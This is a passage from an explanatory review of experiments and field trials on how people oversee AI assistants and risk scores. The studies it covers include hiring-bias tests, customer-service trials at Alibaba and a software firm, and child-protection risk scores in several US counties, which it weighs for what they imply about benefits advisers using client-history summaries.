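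The researchers had 528 members of the public play the applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and also played a game in which they received a small loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality among other facts, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

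Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 had recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed how much each characteristic counted towards an applicant's grade. The professionals followed the two kinds of model equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic models from causing discrimination. Fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

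The European Commission has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed fair and unfair advice equally often. Both can be true if overseers followed either kind only occasionally. They can't have ignored the advice entirely, because the fair models reduced gender bias.

The professionals may have failed to correct the models' bias towards men because following it looked like a way to earn more, rather than because they were inattentive. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% to 92% against 84.5%). In later interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of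 fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

For a client-history assistant, the equivalent would be a summary that emphasises an old note calling a claimant difficult. An office might warn its advisers that summaries can repeat staff prejudice and expect them to allow for it. The professionals in this experiment were given such a warning about the tool they were using, and the warning did not change how often they followed the tool. Removing gender and nationality from the model worked better, but only for gender.

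### The pooled evidence

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, but it did better than people working without AI.

The Los Angeles caseworkers followed the same pattern. With the best assistants, they were 27 points more accurate than their unaided colleagues but at least 20 points less accurate than the assistants alone. The comparison with unaided colleagues matters to an office deciding whether to give its advisers an assistant. The comparison with the assistant alone matters only if the office would consider sending clients its answers unreviewed. Average accuracy on test questions can't settle that choice, because it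 leaves out everything an adviser might learn by talking to the client.

Results also varied widely around the pooled average. Combinations of people and AI tended to perform worse on tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. They tended to gain where people alone were better than the AI, and to lose where the AI alone was better. This is plausible, because someone who knows more than the AI about a task can better judge its suggestions. The same office could therefore get different results when using AI to draft a letter to Mrs Pryce than when using it to decide whether she should challenge the cut.

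People who are more accurate than an AI tool can still become less accurate when they use it. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy* (2024), people labelled educational material with the skills it covers. AI recommendations saved them almost half the time. People who had the recommendations were more accurate than the AI alone, but less accurate than people working without it. An office with a long queue might accept lower accuracy to save time, but it would need to know that accuracy could fall.

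Mollick describes a similar result with management consultants. He and his colleagues chose a business problem that the AI would get wrong, one that combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Consultants working alone solved it 84% of the time, while those using AI solved it only 60% to 70% of the time. The experiment shows how much a wrong suggestion can reduce skilled people's accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often such problems arise at work, because the researchers picked this one to make the AI fail.

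Those experiments, and all the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, used models that are now several generations old. Newer models are right more often, so AI alone does better than people on more tasks. If the pattern in the pooled studies holds, that would make it harder for reviewers to improve on the AI's answers. The default-judgment reviewers did generally improve on their assistant's work, but they had a set list of requirements to work through, while the Los Angeles caseworkers had to rely mostly on what they already knew.

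### What a single session leaves out

The caseworkers took their test in a single session, as participants do in most experiments of this kind. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine. Only 51 accounted for how people change as they get used to a tool.

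Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that a short trial combines. Suppose an adviser who has never had an assistant gives correct advice to 70 clients in 100. On her first day with one she manages 78, but after six months she has stopped opening the file and manages 74. The immediate effect is a gain of eight clients and the habituation effect is a loss of four, so the overall gain is four. If the assistant then goes offline and she manages only 66, she has also lost some of her original skill, and Wang and Baiocchi count the drop from 70 to 66 as a skilling effect.

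Advisers may instead learn which kinds of suggestion to distrust, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the weaker algorithm seem to have done, in which case a one-day trial would understate the benefit. The food-benefit experiment gives only limited evidence of such changes. As the test went on, accuracy rose by about 0.1 percentage points per question among caseworkers who saw suggestions and fell by about 0.3 among those who did not. The fall looks like tiredness, so part of the 21-point gain may have arisen because the long test was more tiring without suggestions.

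Randomly switching the assistant on for some clients and off for others doesn't isolate its effect, because the same adviser sees both kinds of client and may carry habits formed with the assistant into cases where she works without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose instead that some advisers have the assistant throughout a trial, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing new and long-standing users on the same date would show habituation. Comparing advisers who have just lost the assistant with those who never had it would show whether the former users had forgotten how to work without it.

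## Field trials in customer service

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the Chinese shopping company Alibaba tested an AI assistant on customer service agents during four weeks of ordinary work in early 2024. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 agents chosen at random and withheld it from another 3,045. All of them had been in the job for less than a year, most for four or five months. The data cover about 2.56 million chats from the four weeks before the assistant was introduced and the four weeks of the trial.

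The agents handled refunds, returns, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. Every agent had a panel beside each chat with the customer's order history and earlier contacts, and a searchable library of standard replies and procedures. The assistant added two lines of text near the start of a chat. One stated the customer's problem, such as a pending exchange, and the other proposed a next step, such as speeding up the exchange. The agent could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it. Alibaba built the tool on its own Qwen language models and trained it on past chats, order details and customer information.

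The Alibaba trial is among the closest field tests of a client-history assistant, but it doesn't test recall. Both groups of agents could already see the customer's history, so the trial measures what a diagnosis and a proposed solution add to it. The history was also only a few orders, which an agent can look over in seconds, whereas Mrs Pryce's file has 300 notes. An assistant that condensed her file could save an adviser far more reading than Alibaba's tool saved its agents, but its mistakes would be far harder to spot.

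A test of recall would need to give client history to some staff and not to others. Zeng, Clyde and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *The Impact of Customer Information on Service Supply and Demand* (2026), giving randomly chosen broadcasters on a live-streaming platform information about customers at the start of an encounter. They concluded that such information can increase both the supply of service and the demand for it. Because broadcasters don't give advice, the experiment has no bearing on whether advice improves.

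### Speed, ratings and repeat contact

Taobao agents with access to the assistant used its suggestions in about 22% of their chats, usually without editing them, and about 18% of these agents never used it. The effects of use in the table are estimates of what would happen if an agent went from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them, so they are about four times the effects of access.

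| Outcome | Before the trial | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 8% shorter | 28% shorter |
| Length of chat | 475 seconds | 1% shorter | 4% shorter |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers giving a 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | 39% | No change | No change |

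(Ni and colleagues give 32% for the effect of use on identification time, because they read a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage. Converting it gives 28%.)

These gains are small for a manager deciding whether to buy the tool. Access saved about six seconds on an eight-minute chat, and among customers who left a rating, about one fewer in every 80 was dissatisfied. The trial was also large enough to show that access is unlikely to have changed the rate of repeat contact by more than about half a percentage point in either direction.

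The evidence for faster diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for better ratings. Agents who had access but never used the assistant were no quicker to identify problems, as expected, but their ratings rose by 0.039, almost as much as the 0.042 for everyone with access. This rise was not statistically significant, and Ni and colleagues treat it as support for their assumption that access has an effect only when agents use the assistant. But the estimate is so close to the overall effect that something other than the suggestions could have raised the ratings.

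### Why customers were happier but came back as often

Ni and colleagues point to Alibaba's rules on what an agent may offer, which did not change during the trial. If a customer wants a refund that the rules don't allow, the assistant helps the agent understand the request sooner and reply faster, and the customer may give a better rating. But the agent still can't grant the refund, so the customer may contact customer service again the next day.

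Agents who used the assistant replied faster and sent more messages for each one they received, even after the opening stage, when it no longer offered suggestions. Their customers wrote shorter messages, sent more brief replies such as "yes" and "okay", and uploaded about one fewer picture for every ten chats. Ni and colleagues interpret this as a sign that customers had less work to do.

That may be right for refunds, where repeat contact didn't rise, but in a benefits office, less input from the client could be a warning sign. Mrs Pryce's adviser needs to learn things that aren't in the record, and a client who hears a confident summary of her case may just agree with it. If the adviser says "so you missed the call and you'd like to rebook", Mrs Pryce may say yes and never mention her hearing.

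Repeat contact is a noisy measure, but without it Alibaba would have concluded from ratings that service had improved, and would not have known that customers had to come back just as often.

### Gains for the weakest agents and losses for the best

Ni and colleagues also divided the agents into fifths by their average customer rating before the trial. The table gives the effect of access for each fifth.

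| Earlier ratings | Chats in which agents used the assistant | Customer rating | Customers giving a 1 or 2 | Back within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | −21.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Second | 25% | +0.19 | −5.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Middle | 22% | +0.08 | −2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Fourth | 18% | −0.02 | +0.7 points | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

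Agents in all five quintiles identified problems faster. The changes in ratings and dissatisfaction were statistically significant in all quintiles except the fourth, and the change in repeat contact was significant only in the highest quintile. On these figures, the assistant greatly helped the weakest agents and made the best ones worse.

Part of this pattern would probably have appeared without the assistant, through regression to the mean. Each agent had received about 37 ratings in the four weeks before the trial, and individual ratings varied so much that an average of 37 ratings has a standard error of about 0.3. Some agents were therefore in the highest or lowest fifth partly by luck, and both groups' ratings would tend to move back towards the average afterwards.

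The analysis can remove this drift by comparing agents who had the assistant with control agents in the same fifth. The regression table lists adjustments for each agent and each day, but none for how each fifth changed over time. If the analysis had no such adjustment, its estimate of the assistant's effect would include some of the drift.

The results suggest that this happened. Among agents with the assistant, the average rating in the lowest fifth rose by 0.80 between the two periods, almost the same as the estimated effect of 0.81. If the estimate were right, the lowest-rated agents without the assistant would hardly have recovered after an unlucky month, which is implausible. The estimated effects of use are even less plausible. They imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the average rating in the lowest fifth from 2.2 to 4.3 and lower it in the highest fifth from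 4.0 to 2.5, changes that two lines of text at the start of a chat are unlikely to produce.

Ni and colleagues give before-and-after ratings by fifth only for agents with the assistant, so a reader can't check how the control agents changed. This doesn't affect the overall results, which compare all agents with the assistant to all agents without it, but it makes the table too weak a reason for an office to withhold an assistant from its best advisers. The rise in repeat contact is harder to explain as drift, because the researchers sorted agents by ratings, but it is small and does not differ significantly from the zero effect in the lowest fifth.

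### Divided attention or too much trust

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how the highest-rated agents divided their attention. Taobao agents handle two or three chats at once. When the highest-rated agents used the assistant, they spent about a quarter more time in other chats and took about 9% longer to reply, with the longest delays after the opening stage. Their customers were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes, but not significantly more likely to come back later. This would make sense if customers were returning because the agent had neglected the chat.

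The evidence for this explanation is at most suggestive, and Ni and colleagues say that it is consistent with disruption but doesn't prove it. The increase in time away is only marginally significant. Half of the switches led to the opening stage of another chat, where the assistant makes work easiest, but the share was about the same or higher among the other agents. Agents with a lucky month may also have been unusually attentive that month, in which case their attention would have returned to its usual level with or without the assistant. This problem might affect advisers who answer several webchats at once, but not those who see one client at a time.

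They doubt that the best agents trusted the assistant too much, mainly because these agents used it much less often than the lowest-rated agents did. But an agent who rarely uses an assistant can still accept its wrong suggestions, so a better test is whether agents could tell good suggestions from bad ones. Ni and colleagues compared the problem named in each suggestion with the category the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that did not. Agents in the highest fifth used 19.7% and 15.5%, respectively.

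Agents therefore accepted mismatched suggestions almost as often as matching ones, much as the Los Angeles caseworkers followed good and bad assistants at similar rates. A mismatch wasn't always an error, because the researchers matched suggestions by keyword and counted vague ones, such as an offer of help, as mismatches unless it was the customer's first contact. Even so, the figures are weak grounds for ruling out overreliance. Across the fifths, agents took an average of about six to eight seconds to decide, long enough to read two lines of text but not to look far into a customer's history.

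Alibaba surveyed agents anonymously five months later and received 834 valid responses. About 52% said they tended to follow the assistant on complex cases that required a review of the customer's history, and 67% said they did so when busy. Checking is hardest in both situations. But the trial logs don't fully match the survey. Agents used the assistant slightly less when they had more chats open, and slightly more when a customer was making contact for the first time.

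### The rollout at a software company

The best-known field study of an assistant for service agents, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found larger gains in speed. Among 5,172 agents, access to the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. The agents gave technical support to small American businesses that used a large company's software, and most of them worked in the Philippines.

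The tool used an early model from OpenAI's GPT family, and the company introduced it mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. The tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents, using what the customer had said in the current conversation, such as which version of the software she owned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not describe any search of her earlier contacts, so the study is less relevant to the recall of client history than the Taobao trial is.

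Managers chose when each agent got the tool, and colleagues on the same team started at different times because training places were limited. The researchers compared agents who had the tool with those who didn't have it yet or never got it, adjusting for each agent's usual performance and time in the job. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because managers might have picked agents who were about to improve. The company also ran a small randomised pilot, but the researchers couldn't identify its control group, so they compared its 22 treated agents with other colleagues and found similar gains.

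Most of the extra resolutions came from agents working faster. With the tool, their average chat time fell by 3.7 minutes from 43 minutes, and they handled more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction in surveys did not change. An alternative analysis, based on when each agent's team began using the tool, found a statistically significant rise in the share resolved. The 15% figure does not mean that each customer received 15% better help.

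Customers' messages to the agents became markedly more positive, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Satisfaction survey scores did not improve, however, so a company's assessment of the tool would have depended on which measure it used.

The difference in speed between the two studies is probably due partly to the type of work. A software problem can take 40 minutes to diagnose, so a good suggestion can save several minutes. Taobao chats last about eight minutes, and the agents already had standard replies they could use. An adviser with a long, disorganised file might save more time than a Taobao agent, but neither study measures how much.

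### Novices, experts and what agents learned

The software support agents with the lowest earlier performance resolved 36% more problems per hour with the tool, while those with the highest showed no gain. New agents also improved faster with the tool. After two months in the job, they did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The company had trained the tool partly on conversations by its top performers, so it may have spread their methods to the other agents.

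The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and received slightly lower satisfaction scores after getting the tool. Regression to the mean could have contributed to these declines too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no strong sign of it, but they checked problems resolved per hour, not the quality measures that fell.

Sorting agents by tenure gives more convincing evidence, because tenure doesn't depend on a lucky month. Agents with more than a year's experience also showed small but significant declines in quality. Together with the Taobao results, this makes some loss of quality among experienced staff plausible, though probably much less than Taobao's table implies.

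Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more open to overreliance as an explanation than Ni and colleagues are. Agents with more than a year's experience followed fewer suggestions at first, but after five months they followed about as many as newer colleagues. The most skilled agents also followed more suggestions over time, even though the tool slightly lowered the quality of their work. They may have found it easier to accept an adequate reply than to write a better one.

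The researchers used software outages to test whether agents had learned from the tool, which occasionally stopped offering suggestions for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents who had used the tool for only a month handled chats little faster than they had before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the start, but not among those who had ignored most of them.

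This suggests that assistants may not erode skill, but the evidence is limited. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, and agents chose how closely to follow the tool. The researchers could measure only chat length during outages, so they can't say whether agents had become better at solving problems or just quicker to finish.

Advisers may also not learn from summaries of client histories the way agents learn from a tool like this. An agent who picks up a better way to diagnose a login problem can use it with the next customer, but an adviser who reads a good summary of one client's file learns nothing about the next client's. If the assistant goes offline, she has to read the next file herself.

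### Wrong answers that nobody reports

Neither study had experts grade the agents' answers. If an agent wrongly refused a refund and the customer believed him, the Taobao data could record a satisfied customer and no repeat contact. The researchers checked the assistant's diagnoses against the agent's own classification, but this doesn't solve the problem because the assistant's suggestion may have influenced that classification.

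Both tools are also old. Newer models would probably make better diagnoses than the Qwen models of early 2024 or the GPT model in the software company's tool. But if customers kept coming back because of Alibaba's rules, a better diagnosis would not help them unless agents were also allowed to offer more.

Three days is long enough to find out whether a parcel problem has been resolved, but far too short to judge much of the advice that caseworkers and financial advisers give. If Mrs Pryce accepts the cut to her payment, she may leave the office content and fall behind on her rent four months later. A trial would have to follow clients for months to detect that kind of harm, as researchers have done with families in child protection.

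## Field trials of scores built from family records

American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect. They can't visit every family, so staff must decide within minutes which ones to investigate. In some counties, staff see a score from 1 to 20 that summarizes the family's history with the authorities. Researchers have followed the children afterwards, in one trial through hospital records, so these studies can detect harm that appears months after a decision.

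### From years of records to one number

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested such a score in one of Colorado's largest counties. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand developed it. Their software turns a household's records into several hundred variables, mostly about earlier contact with child protection, and combines them into a probability:

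p = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a variable, such as the number of earlier referrals, and each b is its weight. The developers estimated the weights from about 500,000 past records using LASSO, a method that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. The result, p, is the estimated chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. The software then converts p into a score from 1 to 20. At a score of 1 the chance is below 0.5%, at 15 it is 14% and at 20 it is 48%. If one referred child later enters foster care and another does not, the first has the higher predicted chance about 76% of the time.

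The score does not reflect the new allegation, because the text of the call never reaches the state's servers. A child with no history can therefore have a very low score even when the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

Scores and client-history assistants both condense old records, but a score contains no facts about the client. If Mrs Pryce's benefits office scored her risk of losing her payment, the screen might show 17 and nothing about her hearing. Her adviser would know that the file deserved attention but would still have to read it. A written summary could tell the adviser about the agreement to write. It could also omit the agreement and still look complete, and there is little risk of that with a score.

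### The Colorado trial

For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to go through new referrals. One member looked up the family's history while another took notes. The team heard the allegation read aloud and then opened the tool, which showed scores for households in the treatment group but not the control group. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do. The trial covered 4,681 children, and households that were reported again stayed in their original group. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

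Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, so their main results do not depend on the agency's judgment of which children had been harmed. They counted hospital visits starting 30 days after the referral.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Effect of access | Chance of a difference this large if the score had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 11% |
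| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 7% |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 0.137 | −12% | 34% |
| Drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 6% |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 14% |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 59% |

All six measures fell, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An index of harm combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant at 4.6%. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, a result much less likely to be due to chance. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index or the result for the worst 1%.

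In the 2025 versions of the paper, Grimon and Mills estimated that injury admissions fell by 29%. Other writers still repeat that figure, but the 2026 estimate of 21% replaces it. A fall from about 17 injury admissions per 100 children to 13 would still be a large return on a tool that cost about $280,000 over two years, though the evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Repeat referrals to the agency fell by only 5%, which could easily be chance.

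A temporary fault kept the team from seeing a score for 11% of the children in the treatment group. These children fared about as well as the control group, which supports the view that seeing the score made a difference.

The effects by group are less certain. Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families came to significantly more harm than other children. Black children also came to more harm, though that estimate was imprecise. With the score, the estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant narrowing, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used their statistics software.

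The researchers found a clearer change in which Black children the teams investigated. In the control group, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the scores, the two rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

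### What changed in the meetings

Seeing the score did not lead teams to investigate more families. Children with high scores were about as likely to get a visit as children with low ones, whether or not the team could see the score. The tool changed which children teams chose in some other way, apparently for the better. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had used the tool, compared with 6% when it had not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when the team had used the tool, though that result is only marginally significant.

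In the first 2025 version, Grimon and Mills attributed the gains to workers looking more closely at information that the score did not contain. On this account, a team that has the past summed up in a score is freer to consider the new allegation, who has custody of the child and what has changed in the family.

The teams' notes give this some support. When a score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Only the second difference is significant at the 5% level, and it could come from teams commenting on the score itself, since a note that a score was high because of prior referrals would count. Grimon and Mills call this evidence suggestive, and they can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to think about history.

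Harm fell in complicated referrals but barely changed in others. The complicated referrals were those where the notes recorded uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital for a reason that can suggest maltreatment. This pattern fits the idea that condensed history helps most when there is a lot to take in.

One possible reason a score can improve decisions even if staff don't favour the high scores is that the children at highest risk aren't always the ones a visit would help most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one child has a 40% chance of serious harm, which a visit would cut only to 38% because an investigator was there last month. Another has a 15% chance, which a visit would cut to 5%. Visiting the second child would prevent five times as much harm, although the first has the higher score. In the Colorado county, investigators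 had visited 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the referral.

For client-history assistants, the main limitation of the trial is that the teams looked up the family's records whether or not they had a score. They also worked in groups, with someone assigned to look up the records. The trial therefore supports giving staff condensed history in addition to the file. It did not test having advisers read less of the file, which is largely why offices buy client-history assistants.

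### Comparisons with the score alone

State law requires some investigations whatever the family's history, so no group in the trial had its investigations decided by score alone. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores.

The researchers started with the control group. When workers made the decision that following the scores would have led to, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. When workers investigated a child whose score would not have led to an investigation, the researchers assumed that the child would have done just as well without a visit, which favours the scores. When workers did not investigate a child whose score would have led to an investigation, the researchers subtracted a range of possible benefits from the harm the child actually suffered.

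Workers who could see the scores did slightly better than this generous estimate, unless a visit reduces harm by more than about one standard deviation, which Grimon and Mills consider unrealistic. The difference could be due to chance, so for harm to children the data do not establish the 2025 abstract's claim that humans with algorithm support outperformed the algorithm alone. The data do suggest that letting the algorithm decide would have gained little.

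A second calculation covered children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate. In the control group, later harm to these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule requiring a visit might have helped many of them. When teams could see the score, later harm was 0.1 standard deviations above average. Teams free to ignore the score had apparently already found most of the children a mandatory rule would have caught.

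### A second trial, in Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised evaluation of similar size in another American county, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw a risk score alongside the standard case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for children at lower risk. Access also reduced later referrals for maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

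In both trials, staff made the decision with the ordinary records in front of them, and the children seem to have ended up safer. Finding this at two separate agencies is more persuasive than the Colorado figures alone, several of which are of borderline statistical significance.

However, Northampton's supervisors did more for the children with the highest scores, while the Colorado teams used their scores without favouring high-scoring children. This may be partly because the scores were used at different stages of a case. The Colorado teams were choosing whom to visit and never decided on foster care. Their trial was also too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements.

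The two trials also measured safety differently, one by later referrals and the Colorado trial by hospital records. Referrals could fall because children were safer, or because children in foster care no longer lived with the families that callers had been reporting, even if the placements were unnecessary. Hospital records are less open to this problem, which is a reason to give the Colorado outcomes extra weight despite their imprecision.

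### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Neither trial shows what staff do when condensed history is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, let researchers study this. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-protection hotline have seen a score similar to Colorado's. If a child's predicted risk of foster care falls in the top three of 20 bands, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the family.

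After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some variables, so the scores left out part of some families' histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

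Other information probably made this possible. The workers had the caller's account and could open records on the family's earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and other contact with public services. If the software had counted an earlier case as zero, a worker could still see the case. The Los Angeles caseworkers who failed to tell good suggestions from bad had only a five-line card and their own knowledge.

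Workers could have produced this result without noticing any errors. For example, a family's correct score might be 19 when the screen shows 12. A worker who never looked at the score but judged the family well from the call and the records would investigate, and would seem to have corrected the mistake. Workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's scores after the launch, so they did pay some attention to it. But the study can't distinguish between workers spotting an error and relying on independent evidence that happened to be right.

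The distinction makes no difference to the family, but it suggests that an office designing a check should have staff form a view from other evidence as well as inspect the software's output. The test was also fairly mild, since most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

Of the problems in these studies, the fault most closely resembles a client summary that leaves something out. Part of the recorded history never reached the condensed version. Allegheny's workers still had a reason to open the records, because the score didn't show what had happened to the family. An adviser with a fluent page about Mrs Pryce may feel that they have already read the file, and so see less reason to open it.

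### How workers talk about a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 referrals. In some of these discussions, the team had access to a score much like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral, three of them on the family's history.

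The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in between of little use. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score didn't help them choose. One worker said of a 12 on the 1-to-20 scale, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later entered foster care, but the workers talked only about the score itself.

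Workers accepted a score without question when it matched their own view, but usually looked for faults in the tool when it didn't. Their most common complaint was that a family with many past referrals would score high even if the agency had already dealt with the problems, while a family in a new crisis would score low. One team did not investigate a family despite a score of 19, partly because it considered the concerns about substance use to be "from the past". Workers also objected that the tool did not account for context, such as whether the child still lived with the parent named in the old allegations.

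These objections were partly sound, since the score left out the current report and couldn't distinguish a parent who drank from one who drove the child while drunk. But the workers also misunderstood the tool, expecting a parent's criminal record to raise the score when this version did not use criminal records. And because they never looked for faults in a score that agreed with them, they would have missed cases where the team and the tool were both wrong.

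Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had been inclined to dismiss a child's cuts but reconsidered because of a score of 16. They also found no statistical link between scores and decisions to investigate, but this is weak evidence that the tool had no effect, because Grimon and Mills also found no such link in a trial where outcomes improved.

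When the teams saw the score may explain some of the difference between the two counties. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the team saw the score before deliberating, so it could affect what they discussed. In Douglas County, the team looked at the score only after discussing the case and reaching a view, so they treated a score that disagreed as an objection to answer. The transcripts also come from soon after the tool was introduced, and some workers admitted that they hadn't read the training material.

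Even when a score changes decisions, the change may not last. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limit, only morning teams could see the score. They report modest effects that faded over time, mainly fewer investigations of low-risk families and more use of a less intrusive kind of assessment. The working paper is preliminary. One passage instead describes an increase in investigations of low-risk families, and the researchers could not tell which sessions before the tool's introduction had been held in the morning.

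### Employment predictions that caseworkers ignored

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports an older trial in Swiss employment offices. In 2005, a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers in several offices received a system that predicted how each jobseeker would fare after each available programme. These caseworkers could still assign any programme or none.

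In principle, the Swiss system's predictions were more useful than a child-protection risk score. A risk score estimates what will happen to a person, but staff still have to work out whether stepping in would help. The Swiss system estimated the expected outcome of each option, given the person's characteristics, and recommended the option with the highest value. It used a national database that recorded what had happened to former clients, which their caseworkers often did not know.

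The prediction report made no significant difference to what caseworkers did. According to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, 29% of jobseekers in both groups went to one of the programmes with the best predictions, and only 12% went to the top recommendation. For nearly two-thirds of jobseekers, the caseworker never analysed the report.

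Behncke and colleagues conclude that caseworkers either ignored the system or were overconfident in their own experience. J-PAL adds that they may have feared the tool would later restrict their freedom. Caseworkers may also have had priorities other than getting clients into work. In a separate survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation, and only 25% chose getting them back to work quickly, which the law emphasised. Caseworkers with the first goal had little reason to consult an employment forecast.

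The researchers recommend giving caseworkers incentives to follow the predictions, at least while an office is evaluating such a system. The trial could not show whether the predictions were any good because so few people acted on them, and incentives would make that test possible. A permanent incentive would be risky, because the Allegheny workers did better by departing from wrong scores, and an incentive to comply would have discouraged them from doing so.

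The Swiss and Colorado tools differed in too many ways to say why only the Swiss one went unread. But the Colorado teams opened theirs at a fixed point in a meeting, with colleagues present and managers encouraging them, whereas the Swiss caseworkers could leave a report unopened. If an office gives Mrs Pryce's adviser a history tool but no occasion to use it, the adviser may not read the summaries either. The effect of access would then be close to zero, however good the summaries were.

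### History as a record of surveillance

Critics object that an official history reflects how closely the authorities have watched a family as well as what the family has done. For example, two families might each leave a young child alone for an afternoon. One lives in a crowded building and sees a benefits caseworker every week, and the other lives in a detached house and sees no officials. The first family is more likely to have a referral on file. That referral raises its score, which may lead to another investigation and a longer file. Even foster care, the outcome that the Colorado model predicts, is partly the agency's decision.

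The Colorado developers left race out of the model, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the length of a family's file can stand in for race or poverty. In the European hiring and lending experiment, removing nationality from a model also didn't remove the bias associated with it.

Some of the trial evidence supports the critics. Grimon and Mills calculated that a rule of investigating the highest scores would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers chose without the tool. The extra visits would not have reduced harm to those children more than workers with the tool did, which suggests that the visits may have been unwarranted. Haim and Vaithianathan also cite two studies in which tools used after the decision to investigate may have increased intervention in poorer families in some places.

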